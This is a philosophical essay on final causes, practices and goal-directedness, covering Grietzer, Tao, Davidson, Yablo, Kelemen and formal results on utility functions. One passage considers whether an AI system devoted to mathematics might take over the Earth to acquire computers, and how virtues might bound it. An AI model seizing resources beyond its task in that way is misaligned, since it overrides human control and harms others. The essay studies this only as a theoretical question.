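Peli Grietzer goes further in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), arguing that rational people don't have final goals and that AI systems shouldn't either. He begins with a puzzle about activities such as mathematics and friendship. If a mathematician's reasoning is valuable only for what it leads to, and that is valuable only for what it leads to next, we never find the good in her life. But if her reasoning is valuable only as an exercise of reason, it becomes a ritual, and it hardly matters whether she proves anything. Grietzer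 suggests that each rational act belongs to a practice as a note belongs to a melody.

His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. In *What is Good Mathematics?* (2007), Tao lists 21 ways for mathematics to be good, including rigour, beauty, usefulness, depth and clear exposition, and ends the list with "etc." These qualities have no obvious ranking, and a field can decline if it pursues only one or two of them. For example, mathematicians might keep finding more elegant proofs of classical results without discovering anything new.

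Tao uses the history of Szemerédi's theorem to show how these qualities are connected. Roughly, the theorem is that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Paul Erdős and Paul Turán had conjectured it, and Endre Szemerédi's intricate proof introduced a new way to approximate very large networks by simple ones, which had many other uses. Hillel Furstenberg then looked for a completely different proof and found a link with the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems. Timothy Gowers found another proof that gave much better numerical bounds. Ben Green and Tao drew on several of these approaches to prove that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of every finite length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. They also used a construction from a paper that had been retracted because of an unrelated error.

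Tao observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to produce good mathematics of other kinds. He tentatively suggests that a single notion of quality may underlie them all, and says that the best work often gives mathematicians a sense that it is "on to something".

Grietzer builds on this observation to define a practice as a network of actions, dispositions, standards and resources in which actions that score well by the standards reliably, though not always, cause more high-scoring actions later. He compares excellence in mathematics to health. A healthy tiger tends to be healthy five minutes later, because its health enables it to hunt and its body to repair itself. This tendency is essential to the idea of health, though it doesn't completely define a healthy tiger, since healthy people have it too.

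Mathematical excellence can therefore exist only if, among the *mathematical* things someone could do, the most excellent is usually also about the best for future excellence. There are exceptions. For example, if a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematics on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would do more for the subject than a brilliant proof.

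Grietzer summarises the attitude of someone devoted to a practice as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A scientist should advance science by doing good science, not by bribing or slandering her opponents, even if she is sure that her theory is true. One reason is that she may be wrong, and open scientific competition is a better test of her theory than her own judgment. Another is that bad means tend to take over. Grietzer imagines a democratic government that sets up a secret police to eliminate democracy's enemies and increases the force's budget whenever it reports finding one. The police then have an incentive to keep finding enemies, and may distort the democracy they were meant to protect.

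### Confirming a value or explaining it away

The links between different kinds of good mathematics also matter to how we should think about values. Suppose freedom reliably makes people healthier, richer and longer-lived. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, may conclude that freedom is only a means to these goods, since it would be a strange coincidence if something valuable in itself were also so useful.

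Grietzer draws the opposite conclusion. If a broad value such as freedom or mathematical excellence promotes many narrower ones and they promote it in turn, he takes this as evidence that we have identified something real and worth caring about. He thinks people already reason this way. For example, defenders of quantum physics often mention the technology it made possible to show that it belongs to a flourishing whole, without implying that the technology is all that makes physics worthwhile.

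This is a good answer to the argument from coincidence. If valuable activities tend to sustain one another, we should expect many of them to be useful too. But the causal links would be the same if freedom were only a means, so they aren't enough to show that freedom is more than a means.

Some bad activities also have such links. Among people who admire duelling, a well-fought duel displays courage, skill and style, and inspires more duels. Mela reports that MacIntyre, too, allowed that some practices may be simply vicious. Grietzer could reply that he starts from narrower qualities that already seem valuable, such as clear exposition, and uses the links only to strengthen the case. This is reasonable, but courage and skill also seem valuable, so we need some other reason to reject the duel.

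### Is excellence a final cause under another name?

Mathematical excellence looks very much like a final cause by Peirce's definition, because it is a general kind of result that mathematicians reach in many different ways. Tao speaks of a "common goal of greater mathematical progress and understanding". Mathematical excellence also resembles Peirce's developing purpose, because mathematicians revise their standards as they go.

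Peirce's lamp-buyer doesn't mind which oil gives him cheap light, but someone who wants to promote mathematics mathematically cares how she does it. She won't advance a promising theory by threatening its critics, even if the threats would work.

Grietzer mainly denies that people have goals they can value separately from the actions that lead to them. In a note, he describes a consequentialist roughly as someone whose ranking of complete histories of the world depends very little on whether she herself performs the action she is considering. Many familiar goals can't be separated from the action in this way. Someone who wants to climb a mountain doesn't get what she wants if a helicopter drops her at the summit. So the claim that rational people don't have goals is true only in a narrow sense, if at all. Grietzer's account removes the further goal, but everything he says about mathematics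 is compatible with a final cause that consists in doing something well, as Aristotle thought happiness did.

### Rewriting a practice as a utility function

Grietzer admits that we can rewrite any pattern of choice as a utility function, and he supplies one himself for qualities such as honesty and kindness. For honesty, we can write the value of an act *a* as:

U(*a*) = *f*(how honest *a* is) + *g*(how honest her later acts will be, on average or in total, if she does *a*)

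Both parts have an upper limit, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose that *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3, and that the woman is reporting which plants she found on the north slope. An accurate report scores 9 + 1 = 10. If she invented a rare orchid, she might win a paid post that let her be scrupulous for the rest of her life, but the invention would score only 1 + 3 = 4. Because *g* is capped at 3, no amount of later honesty could make up for the 8 points lost on *f*. She would still accept a small loss on *f* for a larger gain on *g*. A slightly vaguer report that left her time to set up a system for checking her records might score 8 + 2.5 = 10.5.

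Like the function that counted the miles she walked, this one applies the same standard to every case, so it is more than a list of her habits. It also gives special weight to the choice she is making now. A lie she might tell tomorrow counts today only through *g*, but tomorrow it will count through *f*. A person who only wanted as few lies as possible would give a lie today and a lie tomorrow the same weight.

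Grietzer thinks it is a mistake to treat the total excellence of a practice as a quantity to maximise everywhere. If Aristotle's philosophy is among the best ever written, we would have to decide whether to fill the universe with civilisations that each produce their own Aristotle, and whether a second Aristotle should count for less because he repeats the first. Grietzer thinks any answers would be arbitrary. A philosopher deciding what to write never has to answer such questions, because she only needs to compare ways the existing practice might continue.

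A complete utility function ranks every pair of options, including those the practice leaves unranked, so rewriting the practice as one adds preferences that its members don't have. Incomplete preferences would avoid this problem. The rewriting also hides the fact that the standards develop, unless we use a new function whenever they change. For ordinary choices over a short period, however, a utility function and causal facts would predict much the same behaviour, and the remaining disagreement is about which description explains it.

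### What stops a practice from taking over?

A devoted mathematician could always use more time, money and computing power. Grietzer asks whether an AI system devoted to mathematics might take over the Earth to get more computers. His first answer is that the system would care about influencing the future only through mathematical work, which doesn't include taking over the Earth.

Grietzer sees that this isn't quite enough, because it is hard to say where doing mathematics ends. A mathematician at work picks up a pen, turns pages, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI system might open a programming tool, search for papers or collect more hardware. He thinks that practices have natural boundaries, much as organisms do, but he doesn't say exactly how to find them.

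Grietzer's second answer is that practices need *support practices*, which have standards of their own. Mathematicians need someone to build their offices, and a couple may need a therapist. A good therapist helps the couple's relationship without becoming part of it or running it for them. This standard covers how to help the couple, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Grietzer points out that a therapist on Mars could serve one couple extremely well and still strip the Earth of resources to do so.

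So he turns to virtues such as kindness, honesty, care and respect, which he treats as practices that apply to everything a person does. A kind therapist, for example, would not ruin the Earth for the sake of two clients. This limit is sensible and resembles MacIntyre's view that practices need justice, courage and honesty. MacIntyre thought that without these virtues, practices could not resist the institutions that support them, such as universities and chess clubs, which have to compete for money and status.

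A critic in the discussion of *Aligning to Virtues*, a 2026 proposal for AI systems, asks whether anyone would want a scrupulously honest and fair AI to run the US aviation authority if it didn't think hard about consequences. The second part of Grietzer's rule does not meet this objection, because under it an honest agent considers future honesty, not crashes. Grietzer can add care to the list of virtues, but care can conflict with honesty, and someone then has to balance the two. He leaves open whether the virtues are separate practices in harmony or share some deeper excellence.

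The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the woman's brother falls ill in the week the orchids flower. To be kind, she must not abandon him, but that doesn't settle how many hours she should spend at his bedside. Grietzer describes human flourishing as the harmonious interaction of all our practices. This is very like an inclusive end, and it leaves open the same question of how much room each part should have.

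### After the book

If the woman's habits form a practice, she should behave differently in some situations from someone whose habits serve only the book. The fence across the hills doesn't distinguish the two, since either would look for the same plants elsewhere, but other changes are more informative.

| What happens | If her habits serve only the book | If they form a practice |
|---|---|---|
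| The book is in print | The habits fade unless they find another use | She takes up questions that the book left open |
| A publisher offers to finish the book at once with a better artist's drawings | She accepts and stops drawing | She may refuse, or accept and go on drawing |
| A tremor stops her from drawing | She hires an illustrator, and her other habits go on as before | Her walks and reading suffer too, unless she finds another way to train her eye |

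The third case is the best test of whether the habits support one another. A goal gives her a reason to replace whatever she can no longer do. An illustrator can make the pictures for her, but if drawing also taught her what to notice on her walks, the illustrator can't replace that.

Someone who believes in a shared goal could say that she wanted all along to make the book *herself*, or to keep learning about plants. Wanting to make the book herself explains why she refuses the other artist's drawings, but not why she continues after publication. Wanting to keep learning about plants explains both, but it is hardly a further goal, because the practice consists of learning about plants.

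The practice can also explain more of her early years than the book can. Suppose that careful drawing taught her to see more, and that seeing more led her to walk slowly and to choose Linnaeus over Virgil. Her habits would then have come together because they supported one another, and once she accepted the standards of botanical drawing, she could also have made mistakes in drawing a leaf. But if she walked slowly because of a bad knee and read Linnaeus because the library had little else, the same habits would not have formed a practice in those years, however well they suited one later.

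## Does an end explain anything that ordinary causes do not?

Even if the woman's habits supported one another, each step had an ordinary efficient cause. Drawing sharpened her eye, and her sharper eye slowed her walks. A historian could describe all the years before her friend's visit in this way without mentioning a book, a practice or any other end. Many philosophers think such a history would leave nothing out. They have argued for this in several ways, but some of their arguments count against only one kind of end.

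### Does the end come too late?

Baruch Spinoza complained in Part I of his *Ethics* (1677) that people who explain nature by final causes treat effects as causes and put what comes later before what comes earlier.

In Part IV, Spinoza himself described one way to explain an end through ordinary causes. People say that living in a house is the final cause of building it. He took this to mean only that a man imagined the comforts of home life and therefore wanted to build a house. The man's desire came before the house and caused it in the ordinary way.

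Explaining behaviour by a desire works for people who have the end in mind, but Ernest Nagel objected that it leaves out other goal-directed processes. As Okasha explains, Nagel thought that a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed, although nothing in the tadpole resembles a desire to be a frog. Ernst Mayr appealed to an inherited program instead of a desire. A salmon carries the instructions for its journey before it sets out, so the cause still comes before the behaviour. In selected-effect theories, the cause is further back, in what earlier copies of a trait did.

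Peirce's appeal to kinds of result also avoids the paradox, since Hulswit calls it a category mistake to treat a final cause as an event. But unlike the other answers, it does not explain why the woman tended towards a record of the local plants and not towards a collection of beetles. Every kind of result is dateless, including those she never pursued, so the explanation must lie in something about her or her past. Peirce would say that she had a habit or a developing idea, but then her present habit explains her behaviour in the same way as Spinoza's desire.

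So the objection refutes only the view that a future event acts on the past, which hardly anyone holds. But it does show that anyone who explains behaviour by an end must also name something present or past that accounts for the behaviour. A plan could account for it, but she had no plan in the early years. A history of selection could account for it without a plan, but only once some walks have had the right sort of result.

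### Opium and its power

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to induce sleep. A critic of final causes can say that explaining the woman's habits by a tendency towards a book is equally uninformative.

The candidate's answer has some content, since it implies that the opium, not the warm bed, sent the patient to sleep. But it gives us no reason to expect that the patient would heat some milk if we took the opium away. An end does support predictions of this sort. The book implied that the woman would look for the same plants elsewhere if someone fenced off the hills. Neither the list of her habits nor a set of separate powers, one for each habit, includes that new walk.

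A helmsman keeps a boat on course by turning the wheel one way when the wind shifts and the other way when a current pulls. The philosopher Arthur Collins based a theory of action on such cases in 1984, and *Explaining Actions* (Grigore, 2022) sets out his argument. Collins thought that an outcome explains an action only if the agent was disposed to compensate for at least some obstacles to that outcome. For example, someone who flicks a switch to light a room will usually try another lamp if the bulb has burned out.

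Grigore objects that an outcome can stay the same for other reasons. A mathematical function may give the same value for every input, but nobody would say it was compensating for anything. Suppose that all the paths in the valley lead to the chapel. The woman would then reach it whichever path she took, even if she were not heading for it. To find out whether she was, we would have to redirect one of the paths and see whether she left it.

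Collins also suggested that any action compensates for the fact that its outcome would not have happened by itself. This makes the idea too broad, because a falling tree would then compensate for the fact that the ground would otherwise have stayed bare. Grigore concludes that Collins needs a clearer account of compensation to distinguish it from chance and from ordinary causal effects. The most promising account is that the agent's behaviour changes *because* the old route would no longer lead to the result. This excludes the tree and the paths to the chapel, but it relies on a "because" that we still have to explain.

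In a related argument, A. I. Melden held in 1961 that wanting to signal a turn can't cause someone to signal intentionally. He thought the two were logically connected, since nobody signals a turn intentionally without wanting to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives Donald Davidson's reply that a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burnt skin are still separate things. Similarly, we can describe a walk as "research for the book" and still ask whether an interest in the book caused it.

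We should not mistake a description for an explanation. *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* (Stoutland, 2007) gives the example of a man moving his arm. Saying that he means to wave tells us what he is doing, while saying that he is waving to stop a taxi tells us why. Stoutland adds that people often have no further goal, as when someone comforts a child who has fallen off her bicycle. If we say only that the woman draws in order to make drawings, we describe her drawing without explaining it. The book can explain more because it gives one reason for walking, drawing and reading Latin, which are already intelligible as separate activities.

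Appealing to an end is therefore not empty when it leads to new predictions that turn out to be true. But successful prediction isn't enough for explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, and a goal might likewise predict someone's habits without being the reason for them.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose the woman goes to the botanist's lecture. She wants to learn about sedges and to see a friend who will be there. Either would be a good reason to go, but she goes only to learn about sedges. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson asked what makes this true, since a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, quotes his demand that we "account for the force of that 'because.'" Davidson's answer was efficient causation. Her wish to learn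 about sedges, together with her belief that she would learn about them at the lecture, caused her to go, while her wish to see her friend did not.

George Wilson and Scott Sehon deny that we must treat an agent's desire as a cause to explain her action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002), Wilson thought that to explain an act by reasons is to say that the agent *directed* it at some objective. On his account, we mention her desire to indicate that objective, not to cite a cause.

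Sehon added a method for identifying a person's objective. He assumes that people generally act in ways suited to their goals, and that their goals have some value from their own point of view. We should then attribute to someone the goal that makes the most sense of what she does and of what she would have done in slightly different circumstances. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, defends this approach with an example. If you go to a café to meet your friends, then, other things being equal, you would have gone to the cinema if you had needed to go there to meet them. Similarly, if the woman went for the sedges, she would have gone even if her friend had been ill, but would have stayed at home if a historian had replaced the botanist.

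The method usually works, but it can give the wrong answer when someone has a backup reason. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational*, discusses an example from Megan Fritts in which a shopper goes to an egg stall because she is attracted to the stallholder. She also plans to make omelettes, so she would have gone for the eggs even if the stallholder had been away. Her trip therefore doesn't depend on the attraction, although the attraction is the reason she went. Fritts replies that the omelettes are not in fact moving the shopper, so something besides the stallholder's absence would have to change for them to move her. But we can use this reply only if we already know which reason is moving her, and that is what we were using the comparison to find out.

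Sehon thinks these comparisons rest on a basic fact about which goal the agent was directing her behaviour towards. He doesn't claim that the comparisons themselves make an explanation true. Löhrer regards the result as a stalemate, because Davidson's followers say a causal fact singles out the real reason, Sehon says a fact about purpose does, and neither side has independent evidence. Löhrer also points out that the causal theory doesn't help us discover an agent's reason, because nobody can observe the causal chain in her brain and see which desire started it.

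This last point is true but doesn't answer Davidson, who was asking what makes a process have a goal, not how we tell that it has one. Okasha draws this distinction in replying to Nagel, who had rejected Mayr's programs partly because we can't observe them.

Davidson's answer has a serious problem, because a reason can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson came to doubt that anyone could say what the right way is without mentioning purposes again.

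Barry argues that Wilson's side has the same problem. He imagines a hopeless basketball player who throws the ball wildly, meaning to score with the throw. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that starts a fan, and the fan blows the ball into the hoop. The player directed his throw at scoring, and he did score, but he did not score intentionally. So neither side can win just by pointing to deviant cases.

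### Norm and the Martians

Alfred Mele devised a harder case for Wilson and Sehon. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sehon's 2016 book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, describes several versions. Norm decides to climb a ladder and fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his body up the ladder exactly as he planned. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they stop controlling him. His movements suit his goals perfectly, but Mele thinks Norm isn't acting, because the Martians are moving him.

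Sehon replies that Norm *is* acting. He argues that if Norm had planned a murder and the Martians had squeezed his finger on the trigger, we would hold him fully responsible. The reviewer answers that we would hold him responsible only if we already thought squeezing the trigger was something Norm did.

Sehon also imagines Jane, whose finger is paralysed. Doctors fit a device that detects when she is about to move it and a computer that moves it just as she planned. He thinks we would treat these movements like her other actions. The reviewer disagrees and says that the computer moves the finger. Sehon seems right, since paralysed people have used brain implants to control robotic arms, and it is natural to say that such a person picked up a cup. Unlike an implant, though, the Martians could refuse. Whether Norm acts may depend on whether the Martians are more like a replacement nerve or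 an obliging neighbour who fetches the hat.

In another version, the Martians start moving Norm before he has thought about the ladder. Sehon agrees that this is not an action, because Norm would be baffled to find himself climbing. The reviewer points out that people can surprise themselves. For example, a man deep in thought may find himself by the stove because he followed the smell of cookies.

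The most difficult version for Sehon lies between these two. Norm wants to climb the ladder but has not yet decided to, and the Martians move him first. The climb now suits a goal he has, so it seems Sehon should count it as an action. But the desire has no effect on the movement, since the Martians would have moved him without it. The reviewer asks how adding a desire could turn a puppet's movement into an action. Sehon could say that Norm had the desire but was not directing his body by it. This is plausible, but it is hard to see what "directing" means if the desire, the decision and everything else about Norm make no difference to how his body moves.

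Barry draws a similar conclusion too quickly from the original case. He says Norm's goals have no causal connection with what Norm's body does, because the Martians' wish to help causes the movement. But the Martians are carrying out a plan they read in Norm's mind, so his plan is one of the causes. This may be why many people are unsure about the original case and confident about the others.

Capraru accepts that Wilson and Sehon can answer Davidson's original question, but asks them why people do what they have reason to do far more often than chance would predict. This is unsurprising if reasons help to cause actions, but otherwise looks like a cosmic coincidence. Opponents of the causal view could suggest that some third thing causes both the reasons and the actions, but nobody has found it. Stoutland quotes Sehon's admission that the fit between people and his principles is "a brute,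 irreducible fact". Leaving that fit unexplained counts heavily against a view when an obvious explanation is available.

Davidson's challenge therefore succeeds in part. An end explains a particular action only if some efficient cause connects them, whether this is an intention, a learned tendency or an inherited mechanism. But this doesn't make the end dispensable. The older Stanford entry mentions Abraham Roth's suggestion that one explanation can be both causal and purposive. If an animal drinks because it needs water, the need both causes the drinking and explains what it is for. Peirce would agree, since he thought a final cause was helpless without efficient causes, like a court without a sheriff.

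The challenge also applies to the years before the woman thought of a book. Her walks in those years were for finding plants only if finding them helped to keep her walking. It isn't enough that the walks were good for finding plants and that she would have welcomed this as a reason. If she kept going only because the doctor had frightened her, her walks were for her health, however many plants she found.

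### Is there any work left for the end?

Requiring an efficient cause invites another objection. If causes in the woman's brain and muscles are enough to move her up the lane, her purpose seems to have nothing left to do. The argument, which owes most to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, runs roughly as follows:

1. Every movement of her body has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Her purpose is not identical with that physical cause, since somewhat different states of her brain could have gone with the same purpose.
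3. A movement doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, as when two marksmen hit the same man at once.
4. So her purpose does not cause her movement.

Kim put the idea in terms of explanation in 1989. According to the older Stanford entry, he held that two explanations of the same event can't both be right if each is complete and neither depends on the other. The entry notes that this gives us a motive to treat explanations by reasons as non-causal, since they would then not compete with neuroscientific explanations. But anyone who accepts the non-causal view has to answer Davidson and Capraru again.

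Stephen Yablo offered a better reply in *Mental Causation* (1992). He imagines a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's reasoning its being red did nothing. This is absurd, because red is what she learned to peck at. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two are not competing causes like the two marksmen.

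Yablo also explains why "red" is the better answer. He holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which means that it should include what the effect needed and leave out what made no difference:

- *Scarlet* is too specific, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson triangle.
- *Coloured* is too general, because she would not have pecked at a blue one.
- *Red* is proportional.

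Two possible causes of the woman's turn up the wet lane are the exact state of her brain and her intention to look for orchids. She would still have turned if a few neurons had fired a moment later, but not if she had intended to visit her cousin. The intention is therefore a more proportional cause of the turn than the exact brain state.

Fred Dretske's example of a soprano, which the older Stanford entry retells, shows that some general descriptions fail this test. The soprano sings an aria and a glass shatters. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would still have broken if she had sung nonsense at the same pitch and volume. A critic of final causes thinks the woman's purpose is like the meaning. To show that it is more like the pitch, we need evidence that the woman would have moved differently if her purpose had been different.

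Yablo's reply compares an intention and the brain state behind it to red and scarlet, but the comparison is inexact. Two shades of red differ in colour, while two brain states behind the same intention need not differ in anything to do with what the woman intends. The comparison can survive this if the brain state guarantees the intention, as scarlet guarantees red. But a brain state does not guarantee a selected function. On Millikan's theory, the woman's accidental double has no functions, yet the double would set off for the hills in just the same way. The function of a habit therefore can't be what moves someone on a particular morning. It can explain why she has the habit, which is all the selected-effect theory needs it to explain.

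Proportionality also gives Peirce only part of what he wanted. The redness was in front of Sophie when she pecked, but no complete record of the local plants was present in the lane. Yablo's argument lets us say that the woman turned because of a *general* feature of her present state, her readiness to go wherever there were plants worth recording. This answers anyone who thinks that only the most detailed physical description can identify a real cause, but it doesn't show that the kind of result is itself a cause.

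Short's claim that types of outcome can be causes is a little easier to defend. In his example of the lenses, sharper sight is the proportional cause, since the exact shape of a lens mattered only through its effect on sight. But this required earlier lenses to give individual animals sharper sight, so a critic can accept the whole explanation and still deny that a type, which has no place or date, caused anything.

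Compagno (2023), in *Final models*, tries to fit explanations by causes and explanations by ends into one mathematical framework. He starts from Judea Pearl's methods for finding causes in statistics. Ice-cream sales and shark attacks rise together because of hot weather. If someone gave away ice cream all winter, the attacks would not increase, which shows that ice cream does not cause them. In Pearl's diagrams, this intervention deletes the arrow from the weather to the ice cream. Compagno points out that the diagram leaves out why anybody intervened, and he proposes to fill this gap by separating the intended effects of an intervention from its other effects. This may be a useful way to look for purposes in data. But deleting an arrow only helps us work out consequences, and a timer that switched a stove on at random would justify the same kind of deletion without intending anything. So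 the framework can represent ends, but it does not show that they exist.

### A readiness to see purposes

Other critics argue only that people are too ready to see ends, not that ends are impossible. Spinoza thought that because people act for the sake of what is useful to them, they assume that nature does too. The developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen has studied this tendency for many years.

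*Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999) describes an experiment in which American adults and children in the first, second and fourth grades chose between explanations of natural things. One choice was whether rocks are pointy because bits of material piled up over a long time, or so that animals can scratch themselves. The children chose purposes more often than the adults did, for rocks as well as for animals. In a second experiment, children first heard how physical processes form such objects, and only the fourth-graders became less inclined to choose purposes.

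Scientific training reduces the tendency but doesn't remove it. Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, asked 80 physical scientists from leading American universities to judge whether explanations were true. Some of the false explanations gave natural things a purpose, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who could take their time accepted about 15 per cent of these. Those who had to answer within about three seconds accepted about 29 per cent, although they still did well on the control questions. The scientists accepted fewer of these explanations than students, but no fewer than scholars in the humanities.

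These results make a hunch about purpose weaker evidence. For a rough estimate, suppose a scientist accepts 90 per cent of true claims about purpose. If she has time to think, she accepts 15 per cent of false ones, so her acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90/15, or 6. If she is in a hurry, she accepts 29 per cent of false ones, so her acceptance multiplies the odds by only 90/29, or about 3. Someone who accepted every claim about purpose would give us no evidence about which were true, but some of them would still be true.

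A bias therefore can't show that there are no purposes in nature. The experimenters had to decide which of their statements were false, and they relied on what scientists know about rocks and trees to do it. Nobody can classify the woman's habits this way without first investigating them. But the results undermine Peirce's remark that the evidence for the power of ideas stares us in the face, and they should make us cautious about the friend who saw a shelf of notebooks and immediately thought of a book.

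Okasha separates two views that critics often combine. The first is that we project goals onto animals because of a human bias, and that biologists should stop doing it. The second is that talk of goals may be literally false but still help biologists make discoveries, as Kant thought. Kelemen's experiments do not help us choose between these views, because we would need to know whether biologists who think in terms of goals make more successful predictions than those who don't.

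### What survives, and what could settle it

None of the accounts in the table below relies on a future event, so Spinoza's objection about time doesn't apply to them. They also avoid the charge of emptiness if they predict what an agent will do when something blocks the usual route. The remaining difficulties are more specific.

| What the end depends on | Main remaining difficulty | What would help to settle it |
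|---|---|---|
| A plan or intention | Physical causes may leave it nothing to do | Whether changing the intention changes the movement, while changing other details of the brain does not |
| A history of selection | It explains why a habit exists, not what moves the agent today | Whether the habit lasted because of that effect |
| Self-maintenance | Observers may mistake mere stability for a goal | Whether the agent makes up for the loss of one part in a new way |
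| An irreducible natural potential, as Gotthelf reads Aristotle | Chemistry may be enough | A case of growth that the powers of the materials could not produce |
| A kind of result that is itself a cause (Short) | A present disposition or past results may do all the work | Probably no observation, since both views predict the same behaviour |
| A basic fact about what the agent directs her behaviour towards (Sehon) | The match between reasons and actions looks like a coincidence | A reliable match with no causal link between them |

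In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet ran experiments that some people took to show that brain activity starts an action and the conscious intention has no effect. According to the current Stanford entry, most philosophers now think that this conclusion rests on conceptual and experimental mistakes. A sound experiment with that result would seriously undermine Davidson's account and any explanation of the woman's later years by her plan for the book.

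We need a different sort of evidence for her early years. If she had kept a diary, we could check whether she went back to the same slopes more often after walks on which she noticed something new than after dull ones. If she went back equally often after both, finding plants was probably not what kept her walking there, even if the notebooks later made a very good book.

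## Can behaviour show which goal it serves?

A diary would help because it would record how the woman's behaviour depended on its results. Some scientists and philosophers have tried to define goals entirely by this kind of dependence, so that we could discover an agent's goal by observation and experiment. If they are right, her habits could have had a goal for years without anyone, including her, thinking of it.

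### Thermostats, marbles and salmon

In *Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed studying any object by its effects on its surroundings and how these effects depend on outside events. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The three men explained purpose by negative feedback, in which a thing's distance from its goal triggers a correction that reduces it. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

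The salmon whose home stream has dried up is a problem for this definition, because a stream that no longer exists can't send signals to correct the fish's course. A defender could say that the salmon steers by something else, such as the smell of the river mouth, but then the definition seems to make that smell the salmon's goal, not the stream.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, drawing on the work of Gerd Sommerhoff, looked for a more general pattern. According to Okasha, Nagel thought that goal-directed systems have two essential properties. The first is *plasticity*, meaning that they can reach the goal from different starting points and by different routes. The second is *persistence*, meaning that they adjust internally to stay on course when something disturbs them. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent.

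A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim, and it rolls back if we nudge it. Nagel didn't want to say that the marble has a goal, so he added a third condition, "orthogonality", which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. The force that returns the marble depends only on where the marble is, whereas a body could lose water without its kidneys responding. However, the kidneys of a healthy body respond to water loss about as reliably as a marble responds to gravity, so it is hard to say how much independence the condition requires.

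Behaviour also tends to reach several results at once. If swimming upstream takes a salmon to its home stream, and being there allows it to spawn, then its swimming is plastic and persistent with respect to both results. Okasha thinks that choosing one result in such a chain as *the* goal is probably partly a matter of convention. Experiments can separate some results, as the fence and the botanist's lecture separated plants from health and solitude, but they only separate the goals we have thought of. If the woman passes both tests, she may want to record all the local plants, only the ones that flower, or only the ones she hasn't drawn yet.

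### Looking inside and looking outside

Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed because an inherited program starts it, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. Genes completely fix a "closed" program, while learning can modify an "open" one. This view can explain how the salmon's behaviour is goal-directed even if its stream has dried up, and it excludes the marble, which has no program.

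Nagel objected that the knee jerk also follows a program, though few people would say it has a goal. Okasha doubts that genes work much like a program. Whether a gene is active often depends on the cell's surroundings, so the genome is not a fixed set of instructions that starts everything else.

Okasha suggests keeping Mayr's appeal to something inside the organism but replacing the program with a representation of the goal. An animal could compare this representation, which need not be conscious, with its actual situation and act to reduce the difference. This account may not cover every process that biologists have called goal-directed. For a tadpole's development to fit, its genes would have to represent a frog, which is a controversial claim. We also learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by learning how a salamander regrows a leg. Okasha concludes that if these processes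 form a real class, an inner representation of the goal is the most promising candidate for what they share. Otherwise, we may group them only because they all remind us of a person pursuing an aim.

The biologist Daniel McShea instead looks outside the organism. According to his *field theory*, a goal-directed thing moves within something larger that directs it wherever it is. *Field goals* gives the examples of a sunflower that follows the sun across the sky and a self-driving car that steers by satellite signals. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses a dung beetle that moves away from a dung pile wherever it starts. According to the paper, the beetle still needs its eyes, nerves and muscles to do this.

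Field theory explains persistence simply, since a sunflower twisted by the wind is still surrounded by sunlight. But the marble is inside a larger field too, the earth's gravity, so the theory seems to imply that it has a goal after all. The same field can also direct different things in opposite ways. Light attracts moths and repels cockroaches, so the difference must come from the insects. Similarly, the same hills surround the woman and a shepherd looking for a lost sheep. The hills help explain how each of them finds things, but not why the woman is looking for orchids.

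### A goal for any behaviour

The trouble with the marble has a more general, mathematical form. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible history of events, and it is deterministic if it leaves nothing to chance. We can show in two lines that every deterministic policy π maximises some utility function:

1. Let *U* give 1 to every history in which the agent has always done what π prescribes, and 0 to every other history.
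2. Following π guarantees a score of 1, and no history scores more than 1, so no policy does better than π.

This is the bare function from the woman's two walks, extended to everything an agent might do. A policy that involves chance maximises an even simpler function, which gives every history the same score. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that predictions from a constant function like this are never false, but only because they are never informative.

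McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a stronger result. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The theorist tries to explain these responses by describing an environment the system might believe it is in and a condition for success that the system can't observe. The system counts as rational if it maximises the chance of succeeding at least once. They show that every deterministic behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour for some such environment. They prove this with an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour immediately makes later success impossible.

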